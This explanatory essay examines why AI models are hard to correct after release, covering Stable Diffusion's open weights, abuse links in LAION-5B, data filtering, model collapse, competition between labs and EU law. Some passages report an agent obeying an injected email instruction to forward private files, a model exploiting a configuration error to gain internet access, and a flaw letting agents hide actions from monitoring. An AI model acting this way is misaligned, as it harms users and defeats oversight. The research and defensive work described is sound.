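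A business that uses a fixed version of a model avoids sudden changes, but it also misses the corrections that OpenAI makes to newer models. Somebody using another company's app could have been talking to GPT-4o months after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT, perhaps without knowing it. OpenAI can still withdraw the fixed version, which it could not do with an open-weight model that businesses had already downloaded.

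## AI releases that cannot be recalled

OpenAI could retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for everyone on a day it chose. The companies behind Stable Diffusion, an AI model that makes pictures from written descriptions, could not withdraw their model in this way because they had published its weights and people had downloaded them.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, updates reach the downloaded copies only if their owners install them, and owners can also remove many of the built-in safeguards. Unlike old cars, which are eventually scrapped, copies of a model never wear out, and anyone who has one can make more at almost no cost. Publishing weights therefore gives up the option to correct or withdraw the model later, which a provider keeps by hosting it.

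### Stable Diffusion's filters

Stability AI introduced Stable Diffusion in August 2022. In October, Runway, another company that had worked on the model, published version 1.5 on Hugging Face. According to *Report: Legal issue(s)*, a public thread started by Hugging Face employee julien-c, Stability AI called this a leak of its intellectual property and asked for the model's removal, then withdrew the request. Removal would probably have achieved little by then. One participant in the thread was already downloading the files, and another pointed out that the licence gave everyone a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to copy and share them. A third predicted that fewer people would upgrade if Stability AI made later versions more restrictive.

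The next month Stability AI released version 2.0, after removing adult images from its training data. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, as saying that an open model could not contain both children and adult content. A model can combine things it has learned separately, so it might produce abuse images even if its training data contained none. Mostaque added that it is difficult to remove something from a model after training, which is a good reason to filter the data first.

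Some users accused Stability AI of censorship over the filter, but the company had also replaced the text encoder, the part of the model that interprets a user's words. *29th November 2022* (Willison, 2022) notes that many of the old tricks for getting good pictures stopped working. *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022) describes the new pictures as noticeably better, but users had lost skills they had practised. The complaints therefore don't show how many people objected to the filter itself.

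Version 2.1 followed on 7 December. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) explains that the first filter had drastically cut the number of people in the training pictures, which made it harder for users to get good pictures of people. In response to users, the company kept the filter but adjusted it so that it still removed adult content while wrongly rejecting fewer harmless pictures.

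ChatGPT users protested when OpenAI took GPT-4o away from them, whereas anyone who disliked Stable Diffusion 2.0 could keep using version 1.5. Stanford researchers later called version 1.5 the "most popular model for generating explicit imagery", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

### Abuse images in the training data

Stable Diffusion's developers trained it partly on LAION-5B, an index of about 5.8 billion online images and their captions. LAION, a German non-profit, compiled the index from public web pages and let anyone download it. In December 2023, David Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the index included links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

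Thiel, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, mainly compared digital fingerprints of the images with lists of known abuse images, so his team did not have to view the images themselves. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that he found more than 3,000 suspected instances, about a third of which outside organisations confirmed. LAION had tried to filter out such material before release, but 404 Media found public messages showing that its leaders knew some might have got in.

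LAION withdrew its LAION-5B dataset on 19 December 2023 and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024 (LAION, 2024). Before publishing it, LAION checked the index against more than 16 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links, many of them probably already dead. It also removed tens of millions of other entries that its filters had flagged as suspicious.

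People who still had the old dataset could now compare it with the new one and delete any links the new one lacked. The removed links included millions of harmless ones, so the comparison would not reveal which were illegal. But LAION could only urge people to delete the links. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says that when no central authority hosts an open dataset, it is hard to clean the dataset or stop people from sharing it. After LAION released the cleaned version, somebody reported what seemed to be the original on Hugging Face. In *Report*, yjernite, an employee there, recommended that the person hosting it update or remove it.

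### What happened to version 1.5

Cleaning the dataset did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. According to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), the Stanford report had recommended that these models "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible". Thiel praised LAION's work but told reporters that the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models".

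Runway deleted version 1.5 from its Hugging Face page on 29 August 2024, more than eight months after Thiel's report. The company said it had planned to retire models that nobody was maintaining. ABC News reported that a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway a few days earlier why the model was still available.

An identical copy was back on Hugging Face the same day, according to the creation date in a dataset hosted there. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* describes this copy as an archive for purposes such as testing old models. In November 2025, another copy on Hugging Face, which its uploaders labelled "legacy" and "deprecated", showed a count of 2.36 million, apparently of downloads. Hugging Face registers a download for any web request for the files, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, so the count is a poor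 measure of how many people use the model. Even so, many people or programs were still fetching a three-year-old model that its publisher had withdrawn.

| Attempted correction | What it changed | What it could not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2.0, November 2022 | The next model | Copies of earlier versions |
| Withdrawal of LAION-5B, December 2023 | LAION's own downloads | Copies that others had made |
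| Re-LAION-5B, August 2024 | Data for future models | Models already trained on the old data |
| Removal of version 1.5, August 2024 | Runway's page | Downloaded copies, one of which reappeared that day |

Hugging Face could make the model harder to find by deleting every copy on its own site, but nobody could locate and delete all the private copies, however much they spent. This correction can therefore never be complete, unlike those for leaded petrol and railway couplers, but it can still reduce the number of people who get the model.

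LAION could have avoided some of the problem by delaying the release of LAION-5B until it had checked the index against lists of known abuse images. Those lists already existed, and the check would probably have caught many of the links. Thiel told Fortune (2023) that many generative AI projects had been "effectively rushed to market".

### The case for publishing anyway

Thiel found the fault because he could download the dataset, and LAION argues that open datasets are safer for this reason. A company's secret training data could have the same fault without outsiders discovering it. But this is an argument for publishing data more than weights. LAION complains that the developers of many open-weight models, including Meta's Llama, do not disclose their training data.

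Open weights can also help people defend themselves. After agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff asked leading closed models to analyse the attackers' code, but safeguards blocked the requests. The staff instead used an open-weight model on their own computers, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Outsiders can also study an open-weight model closely and publish a repair, but each owner decides whether to install it, and those who find the fault useful will keep the old copy.

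People often keep using old models after better ones appear, which weakens the argument that old models stop mattering. *Stable Diffusion 1.5*, a benchmark by the software company IMG.LY, ranks that model last or nearly last on almost every test and finds that cheap modern rivals produce pictures of more than twice the quality. But The AI Wire reports that 13 of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face date from 2022 and none from 2026. Most of that use is probably harmless, since The AI Wire's main example is a small model that converts sentences into numbers so that search software can compare them.

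Whether an old model becomes less dangerous over time depends on the kind of harm it can do. A model that finds software flaws becomes less useful to attackers once defenders have used newer models to find and fix the same flaws. But a model that can make abuse images does the same harm even if other models can make sharper ones.

The gap between open and closed models affects how long people have to prepare. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models took about three months on average to match the best closed ones. During that time a hosted release can serve as a trial, because people can see what a new ability does while its provider can still withdraw it. But even the fastest correction to bacon or aircraft took two years. A regulator in one country could not easily extend the gap, since Chinese developers released the largest open-weight model in almost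 every month of 2026 up to August, according to The AI Wire.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer who cannot correct a model after publishing it can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it beforehand. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing documents about dangerous biology from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on other subjects. They also withstood attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens (pieces of words).

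In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used ordinary medical knowledge as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They found that removing individual tokens from the training data did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents. Filtering also worked better in larger models. In the largest they tried, it slowed the learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would have. That model was still far smaller than the leading ones, so the trend may not continue.

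Filtering dangerous information out of the training data gives much stronger protection than adding safeguards at the end of training, but a filtered model can still use that information if someone includes it in a prompt or the model finds it through a search tool. Developers can filter out only the dangers they have thought of, and a careless filter also removes useful material, as happened with Stable Diffusion 2.0.

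### AI text in later training data

Even a provider that hosts its model cannot recall text the model has written. Developers pick up some of this text when they gather new training data, because people usually post it without a label and no detector can reliably separate it from human writing.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on text produced by the previous one. The models first lost uncommon material and then became increasingly inaccurate. By the ninth generation, one passage about medieval churches had turned into a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

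When each AI model learns only from documents written by the one before, uncommon material disappears partly by chance. Suppose one document in 1,000 is about a rare disease, and a model that has learned this proportion writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them is about the disease, in which case neither the successor nor any later model can learn about it.

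Keeping the original data prevents this loss. Shumailov and colleagues found much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original data in each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data with adding to it. In a simple statistical model, the error after ten rounds of replacement is ten times the error after the first. If each round's output is added to the earlier data instead, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its first-round value. Adding data also worked better than replacing it in their experiments with language models.

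The second procedure is closer to what developers do, since they can keep text from before 2022. Collapse like that in the first experiment is therefore unlikely. But Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues argue in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that even a small share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. The two results are compatible, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. Old archives also contain nothing about later events, so developers still need new human writing and have to pay more to find it.

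What people write about AI, such as the accounts of Bing Chat's hostile replies now on the web, may also influence later models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of writing about how AI systems behave. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose harmful actions more often in tests, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training to make the models behave well weakened both effects but did not remove them.

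The researchers added synthetic documents in large quantities, so the experiment does not show how much ordinary news stories matter. Developers cannot delete those stories from the web, but the experiment suggests they can limit the effect by leaving the stories out of their own training data or outweighing them with better examples.

### Instructions hidden in data

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses the term "foundational imprints" for early technical and governance choices that leave lasting traces in later AI systems. One possible example is that language models receive the user's instructions and the material they are working on as one stream of text. An agent summarising someone's email may therefore follow an instruction, contained in one of the messages, to forward private files. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

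Databases once had a similar fault, in which text typed into a web form could act as a command. Engineers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no such separation, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that the fault may never be completely fixed. Developers train models to prioritise their users' instructions, which helps. But in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and got past them all, most in more than 90 per cent of attempts.

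Prompt injection is weak evidence that early release locked in a bad design. The flaw comes from how language models work, and there was no safer, equally capable design for ChatGPT's success to displace. But ChatGPT's release did give people a reason to build agents that read email and web pages, and those people now stand to lose if a fix limits what agents can do.

The more promising remedies add protection around the model. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model plans the work from the user's request alone. A second model reads the untrusted material but cannot act, and ordinary software controls where each piece of data may go. The system completed 77 per cent of tasks with provable security in a standard test, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected agent. Businesses could add such a system to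 models they already use, though they would have to rebuild their agents and accept that some tasks would fail.

### A standard without a lock

In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. To let AI agents use its calendar or database, a company sets up an MCP server, a program that receives the agents' requests. The first version of the standard did not specify how a server should check whether someone connecting over the internet had permission to use it. Many early servers ran on their users' own computers, where this omission mattered less.

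The March 2025 edition of MCP added authorisation rules based on a system that websites already used to let one service act for a user on another. That month, OpenAI announced that it would support MCP. In June, another edition tightened the rules so that a permission issued for one server would not work on another. MCP's developers thus corrected the standard within months, early in its spread, and could borrow an existing remedy.

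Publishing a new edition did not change the servers already running, however, and authorisation remained optional. In July 2025 the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers on the public internet and checked 119 of them by hand. All 119 listed their tools without requiring a login. The check doesn't show how many would also have let a stranger use the tools, or how many predated the March edition. But each operator who had left out authorisation would have to add it individually, and some may have forgotten that their server was still running.

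## Whether ChatGPT's release set off a race that weakened safety

Competition among makers may obstruct corrections to a technology, as users, owners and stray copies can. Some critics of the AI companies believe this happened after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They argue that ChatGPT showed how many people wanted a chatbot, so rivals hurried to offer their own, and companies tested their models less to keep up. Eventually, in their view, no company could make a slow or expensive safety change without falling behind.

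Each step in this chain could happen without the next. For instance, companies can hurry without testing less if they hire more testers. Even if every step happened, a race might have started at about the same time without ChatGPT.

### How rivals reacted

Google reacted within weeks of ChatGPT's release. On 22 December 2022, SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) said the company feared people would use chatbots instead of its search engine. 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT* quotes a New York Times report that managers had declared a "code red" and were moving teams to new AI products. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, later said he had not used that phrase himself, but Fortune (2023) notes that he did not deny that somebody had.

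The hurry continued into 2023. The Decoder relayed a Bloomberg report that Google wanted to add generative AI within a few months to all its major services with more than a billion users. Google also planned more than 20 AI products that year, including a chatbot called Bard. Microsoft unveiled Bing Chat in February and had to restrict it ten days later. By April, according to Fortune, Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Bing as the default search engine on its phones, which would have ended a contract worth $3 billion a year.

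These reports rely heavily on unnamed sources, but they agree with one another and the dates fit, so ChatGPT very probably changed Google's plans. Android Authority's *Google might be hitting the panic button to protect Search from ChatGPT* reports that Google already had a chatbot that could rival ChatGPT, but that releasing it might have hurt the company's advertising business. Google may therefore have held back to protect its profits as well as out of caution.

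Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, also had a chatbot, Claude, in 2022, but held it back until another company had released something similar. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the delay as a costly signal, which is a statement or action that causes the sender to lose something if it fails to keep its word. Anthropic gave up possible revenue by waiting, which made its professed concern for safety easier to believe.

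The paper contrasts Anthropic's conduct with the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". Helen Toner, one of its authors, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was criticising a company she helped to oversee. But the paper is about how governments and companies can make their intentions credible, and its case studies cannot show how much companies cut corners or whether they would have done so without ChatGPT's release.

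Anthropic's delay also shows how little one company's restraint can achieve. Anthropic held back to avoid adding to the excitement about AI, but OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway, and Anthropic entered the market a few months later.

### What happened to testing

The most direct evidence that safety testing shrank concerns OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time it gave safety testers from months to days, according to Chivers (2025) in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says that testers had six months for GPT-4, released in March 2023, but sometimes less than a week for newer models. The Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the tests and also found that the testing had become less thorough, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety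 testing* (2025).

If GPT-4's six months of testing ran up to its release, they began around September 2022, before ChatGPT was public. OpenAI evidently continued the testing after ChatGPT became a success. OpenAI shortened its testing at some point in the next two years, as rivals multiplied and it released models more often. Some of those models were small updates that may have needed less testing than GPT-4. Comparing them with GPT-4 alone can't show how much of the change came from competition, let alone how much came from ChatGPT's release.

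Time is also an imperfect measure of testing. Another month of the same tests would not have caught the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, because none of them measured it. A fairer measure would be the number of days and staff that several companies devoted to each release before and after November 2022, with major new models counted separately from minor updates. Companies would have to open their records for anyone to collect these figures.

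Three years after Google's alarm, OpenAI's chief executive used the same phrase, "code red", about Google's progress (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). OpenAI's early success had not shut Google out, although an early lead can shut out rivals in Arthur's model of competing designs. Neither company was safely ahead, so both still had a reason to hurry.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

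Some companies take competition into account in their safety policies. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It committed to first confirming that the risk had changed, and to announcing any adjustment publicly.

This clause makes some sense. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, OpenAI protects few people by refusing to provide it. The reasoning is much weaker for a model that might escape its developer's control, because a second such model adds its own danger, no matter how careless the first developer was.

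Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* attributes the change to competitive pressure and quotes Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, saying that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, said Anthropic was discarding a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself.

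These two changes are better evidence than the testing times that competition weakened safety, because each company made a safeguard depend on what its rivals did. They still don't show that ChatGPT was responsible, since any profitable technology with several makers would give them similar incentives. A company that weakens a written promise may also go on acting cautiously. According to its chief executive, Anthropic began withholding a powerful model in the same month that it dropped its pledge.

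### If OpenAI had waited

Whether ChatGPT's release weakened safety depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had held it back. Google and Anthropic already had chatbots that could compete with it, so somebody would probably have released one before long. OpenAI was also preparing GPT-4, which it released about three and a half months after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 had been the first chatbot that most people tried, Google might have been just as alarmed in the spring of 2023, and the race would have started a few months later.

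In that case people would have met a stronger system without having practiced on a weaker one. This is OpenAI's argument for releasing AI in steps, and it is somewhat persuasive here. But people don't learn much in three and a half months. If the release only brought events forward by that long, both the harm from starting the race early and the benefit of the early warning were small.

The delay could also have been much longer. The Decoder notes that ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI and Microsoft. Without ChatGPT, other companies might therefore have missed the demand and gone on selling language models quietly to businesses for years. Google had its advertising to protect, and Anthropic didn't want to stir up excitement.

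To choose between these histories, a researcher would need to know what each company planned to release before it heard of ChatGPT, how long it intended to test, and how much money investors would have provided without ChatGPT's example. Plans written in October 2022 would help answer the first two questions. For the third, there is no unaffected group to compare, because investors everywhere heard about ChatGPT at about the same time. The evidence that ChatGPT hurried Google is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how much safer AI would be today if OpenAI had waited.

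Such an estimate would also have to include the benefits of the early release. Public use exposed faults and drew the attention of journalists and lawmakers, and some lawmakers wrote new laws in response. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI to advance more slowly but calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

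Competition may even improve safety in some respects. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. He has an obvious interest in believing it, though companies plausibly do compete this way for scarce researchers. The method probably works best for practices that require little sacrifice from rivals. A rival could publish a safety report to please recruits, but is less likely to delay a product by six months for them.

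### The pauses of 2026

Two of the leading companies stopped briefly in 2026, which should have been impossible if no company could accept large losses to make a safety change.

Anthropic announced that it would not broadly release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* (2026) presents the decision as a rare case of an AI company saying no. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

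OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after one of them exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release that month. METR and Redwood Research, which had been reviewing OpenAI's internal systems, reported several more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its product safeguards, but neither organisation had checked the repairs.

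On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up half its lead.

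UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had shifted dozens of engineers to safety and security work from improving its models' abilities, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time.

Tech Trenches is sceptical about the delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to start. Meanwhile, the company released two improved models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress and cost it revenue.

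Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public, in what UA.News calls the largest share offering in history. In September, as the company prepared for the offering, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observed that Anthropic was winning the race it complained about, with two profitable quarters in a row and talk of a $30 trillion market. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* had made a similar point in June, noting that within two weeks both companies had published warnings about AI, released their most powerful models yet and filed to go public.

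Still, the money did not prevent either company from pausing. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also postponed its share offering beyond 2026 while it continued its safety work. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning its delay made the news. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise does not prove that investors liked the delay, but they can hardly have thought it ruinous.

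The strongest version of the race claim is therefore wrong, at least for the two companies that could most easily pause. A company that was behind and needed its next model to keep investors funding it might have had much less freedom to do so. The pauses were also short. OpenAI resumed training less than two weeks after the escape, and we do not know what either company would have done if its safety work had needed a year.

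### Slowing a whole industry

A company that pauses stops only its own work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post hostile to Amodei's plans, notes that Google released four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November. If Anthropic waits while its rivals continue, that may affect who leads the industry more than how fast the industry moves. Collingridge's distinction between fixing an error and steering a technology applies here, because Anthropic can improve the security of its next model by itself but can't set the industry's pace.

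In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which they wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The 1,171 signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders. They warned that AI which automates AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal means of slowing down, which they said did not yet exist. They did not ask for an immediate pause.

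Amodei took up their theme on 12 September in an essay that proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, developers and governments in democratic countries would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would seek an understanding with others, including China. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four largest developers had endorsed a slower pace. Altman also promised to admit outside evaluators (*We must slow the pace*, Financial Express, 2026).

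Whether agreement on this scale is enough depends on what each company would do if its rival slowed down. Suppose there are only two companies. The invented numbers below show how well one of them does under each combination of choices.

| | Its rival slows | Its rival keeps racing |
|---|---|---|
| It slows | 3 | −5 |
| It keeps racing | 2 or 4 | 0 |

If racing against a slower rival is worth 2, each company would rather slow down if the other does, and it should slow down if it thinks the chance of that is more than five in six. Evaluators inside both companies could give each of them that confidence. But if racing against a slower rival is worth 4, a company does better by racing whatever the other does, so even good evidence that its rival had slowed would give it no reason to slow down. Only an outside penalty could change its choice, and the penalty would have to exceed 5 to work even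 if the rival kept racing.

The endorsements in September suggest that the companies saw themselves in the first situation. Yet by the end of November, eleven weeks later, they had signed a voluntary accord at the White House but no new law had passed, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Each company may have doubted that the others would comply. Lawyers may also have held them back, since competitors who agree to limit what they produce can break competition law, and Amodei had said that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Or some may prefer to race while others slow down, whatever they say in public.

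Amodei now wants legal requirements, writing in November that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." He proposed that every company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exemption for safety work. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and for developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each one.

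Critics object to these plans for opposite reasons. Ya Libnan quotes David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, as calling Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford the fixed cost of audits and small ones cannot. Karpf is glad Amodei admits that commercial incentives do harm, but does not think the industry should be trusted to regulate itself.

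Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the plans fall far short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he thinks a slowdown in one country could not last long enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international agreement.

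The pauses so far look short even compared with what Amodei hoped for. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. About nine delays as long as Anthropic's would add up to one year, and every leading developer would have to observe them.

The American government could impose a delay. It restricted two of Anthropic's models in 2026, then lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the reversal as part of a volatile policy. Huamani and Chan report that the White House does not want to lose its lead over China. That worry is more about China than about ChatGPT's users, and it would remain even if every American company were willing to wait.

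## How law treats AI systems already on the market

In the spring of 2023 a single national regulator, Italy's data protection authority (the Garante), made OpenAI change ChatGPT within about four weeks. On 30 March, when ChatGPT had been public for four months, the Garante temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of users in Italy, and OpenAI suspended the service there. The Garante did not have to wait for an AI law because it could use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The GDPR had applied since 2018, and it covers a company's current use of personal data, no matter when the company launched its product.

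### What changed in Italy

Ten days before the order, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other users' conversations. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, the Garante also thought OpenAI had told people too little about how it used their data and had no adequate legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. The Garante's notice of 12 April 2023 listed what OpenAI had to do before the service could return and what could wait until later.

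| What the Garante demanded | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Explain how ChatGPT uses personal data | Published new notices before the service returned |
| Let people object to the use of their data for training | Added a form and a setting |
| Let people correct false information about themselves | Offered deletion instead |
| Ask users their age at once, and verify it by 30 September 2023 | Asked users to confirm their age; the Garante later alleged that verification was missing |
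| Run a publicity campaign by 15 May 2023 | Did not carry it out, according to the Garante |

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023) notes that OpenAI had last revised its privacy notice the day before. The Garante acknowledged in a statement reported by ANSA (2023) that some of the changes also helped people outside Italy and people who had never used ChatGPT.

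OpenAI could move this fast because it mostly changed the product around the model, and none of the Garante's conditions required retraining. Correcting false statements about people might have required it, and The Next Web (2023) reports that OpenAI called such correction "technically impossible". A language model has no separate record for each person that an engineer could edit. The age check was quick to add because it relied on what users said about their age, so a child could pass it by lying.

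### What became of the fine

In November 2024 the Garante decided to fine OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month publicity campaign. One of its main findings was that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. A court in Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026, almost three years after the Garante's original 2023 order.

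PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains that a company with a main office in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator. OpenAI had no such office when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act against it. It set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, which the Irish regulator recognised as its European base in February 2024. The court held that the Garante should then have handed the case to Dublin, as other countries' regulators did. It did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

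ChatGPT's popularity did not cause this failure. The Garante's temporary order worked because OpenAI could not serve Italian users until it complied. The fine came after a long investigation, during which OpenAI's legal position changed. The Irish regulator could still take up the questions the court left open, though it has been slow before. In January 2025 an EU court ruled that the regulator had acted unlawfully by refusing to investigate a May 2018 complaint about Meta.

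The Garante continues to act against other chatbots. In July 2026 it fined the operator of Character.AI €158,000 for faults that included weak age checks, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. This fine was about 1 per cent of the one OpenAI avoided.

### Older systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, works more like a product-safety law than the GDPR does. Many of its duties depend on when a company first placed a system on the market, and Article 111 contains the grandfathering rules. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, changed several of the dates. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text.

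| Already on the market | Before this date | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, pictures, sound or video | 2 August 2026 | Mark their output as AI-generated by 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems used on their own, for instance in hiring or education | 2 December 2027 | Nothing under the high-risk rules, unless the design changes significantly |
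| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | The same |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | Either of the two dates above | Comply by 2 August 2030 |

The Omnibus did not change the first row, which still follows the original Act, reproduced in SpringLex (2024). The Slovenian regulator AKOS points out in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the extra time for marking does not postpone other transparency duties, such as those for deepfakes.

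Suppose two companies sell identical programs that rank job applicants. One places its program on the market on 1 December 2027 and the other on 3 December. Only the second company must meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act on matters such as data quality, risk management and technical documentation. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, as saying that a system like the first company's "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely".

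The exemption also covers copies that the first company has not yet sold. The Omnibus explains that a company that lawfully placed one unit on the market before the date may keep selling others of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. An employer who buys the program in 2032 would therefore get an exempt copy. The company can sell such copies for as long as people want them, whereas American carmakers had to fit rear cameras to every new car once that rule took full effect.

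Exempting unchanged designs can also discourage corrections. Suppose complying with the Act costs each company €400,000. Both discover that their programs mark down people who took time off to care for children. A redesign would cost €50,000 and bring in €100,000 of extra sales. The second company has already paid for compliance, so it profits from the redesign if any new assessment costs less than €50,000. If the redesign counts as a significant change, the first company must also pay for compliance and would lose €350,000, so it is better off financially leaving the fault alone unless another law or its customers force it to act. Boeing had a similar reason to keep amending the old 737 design.

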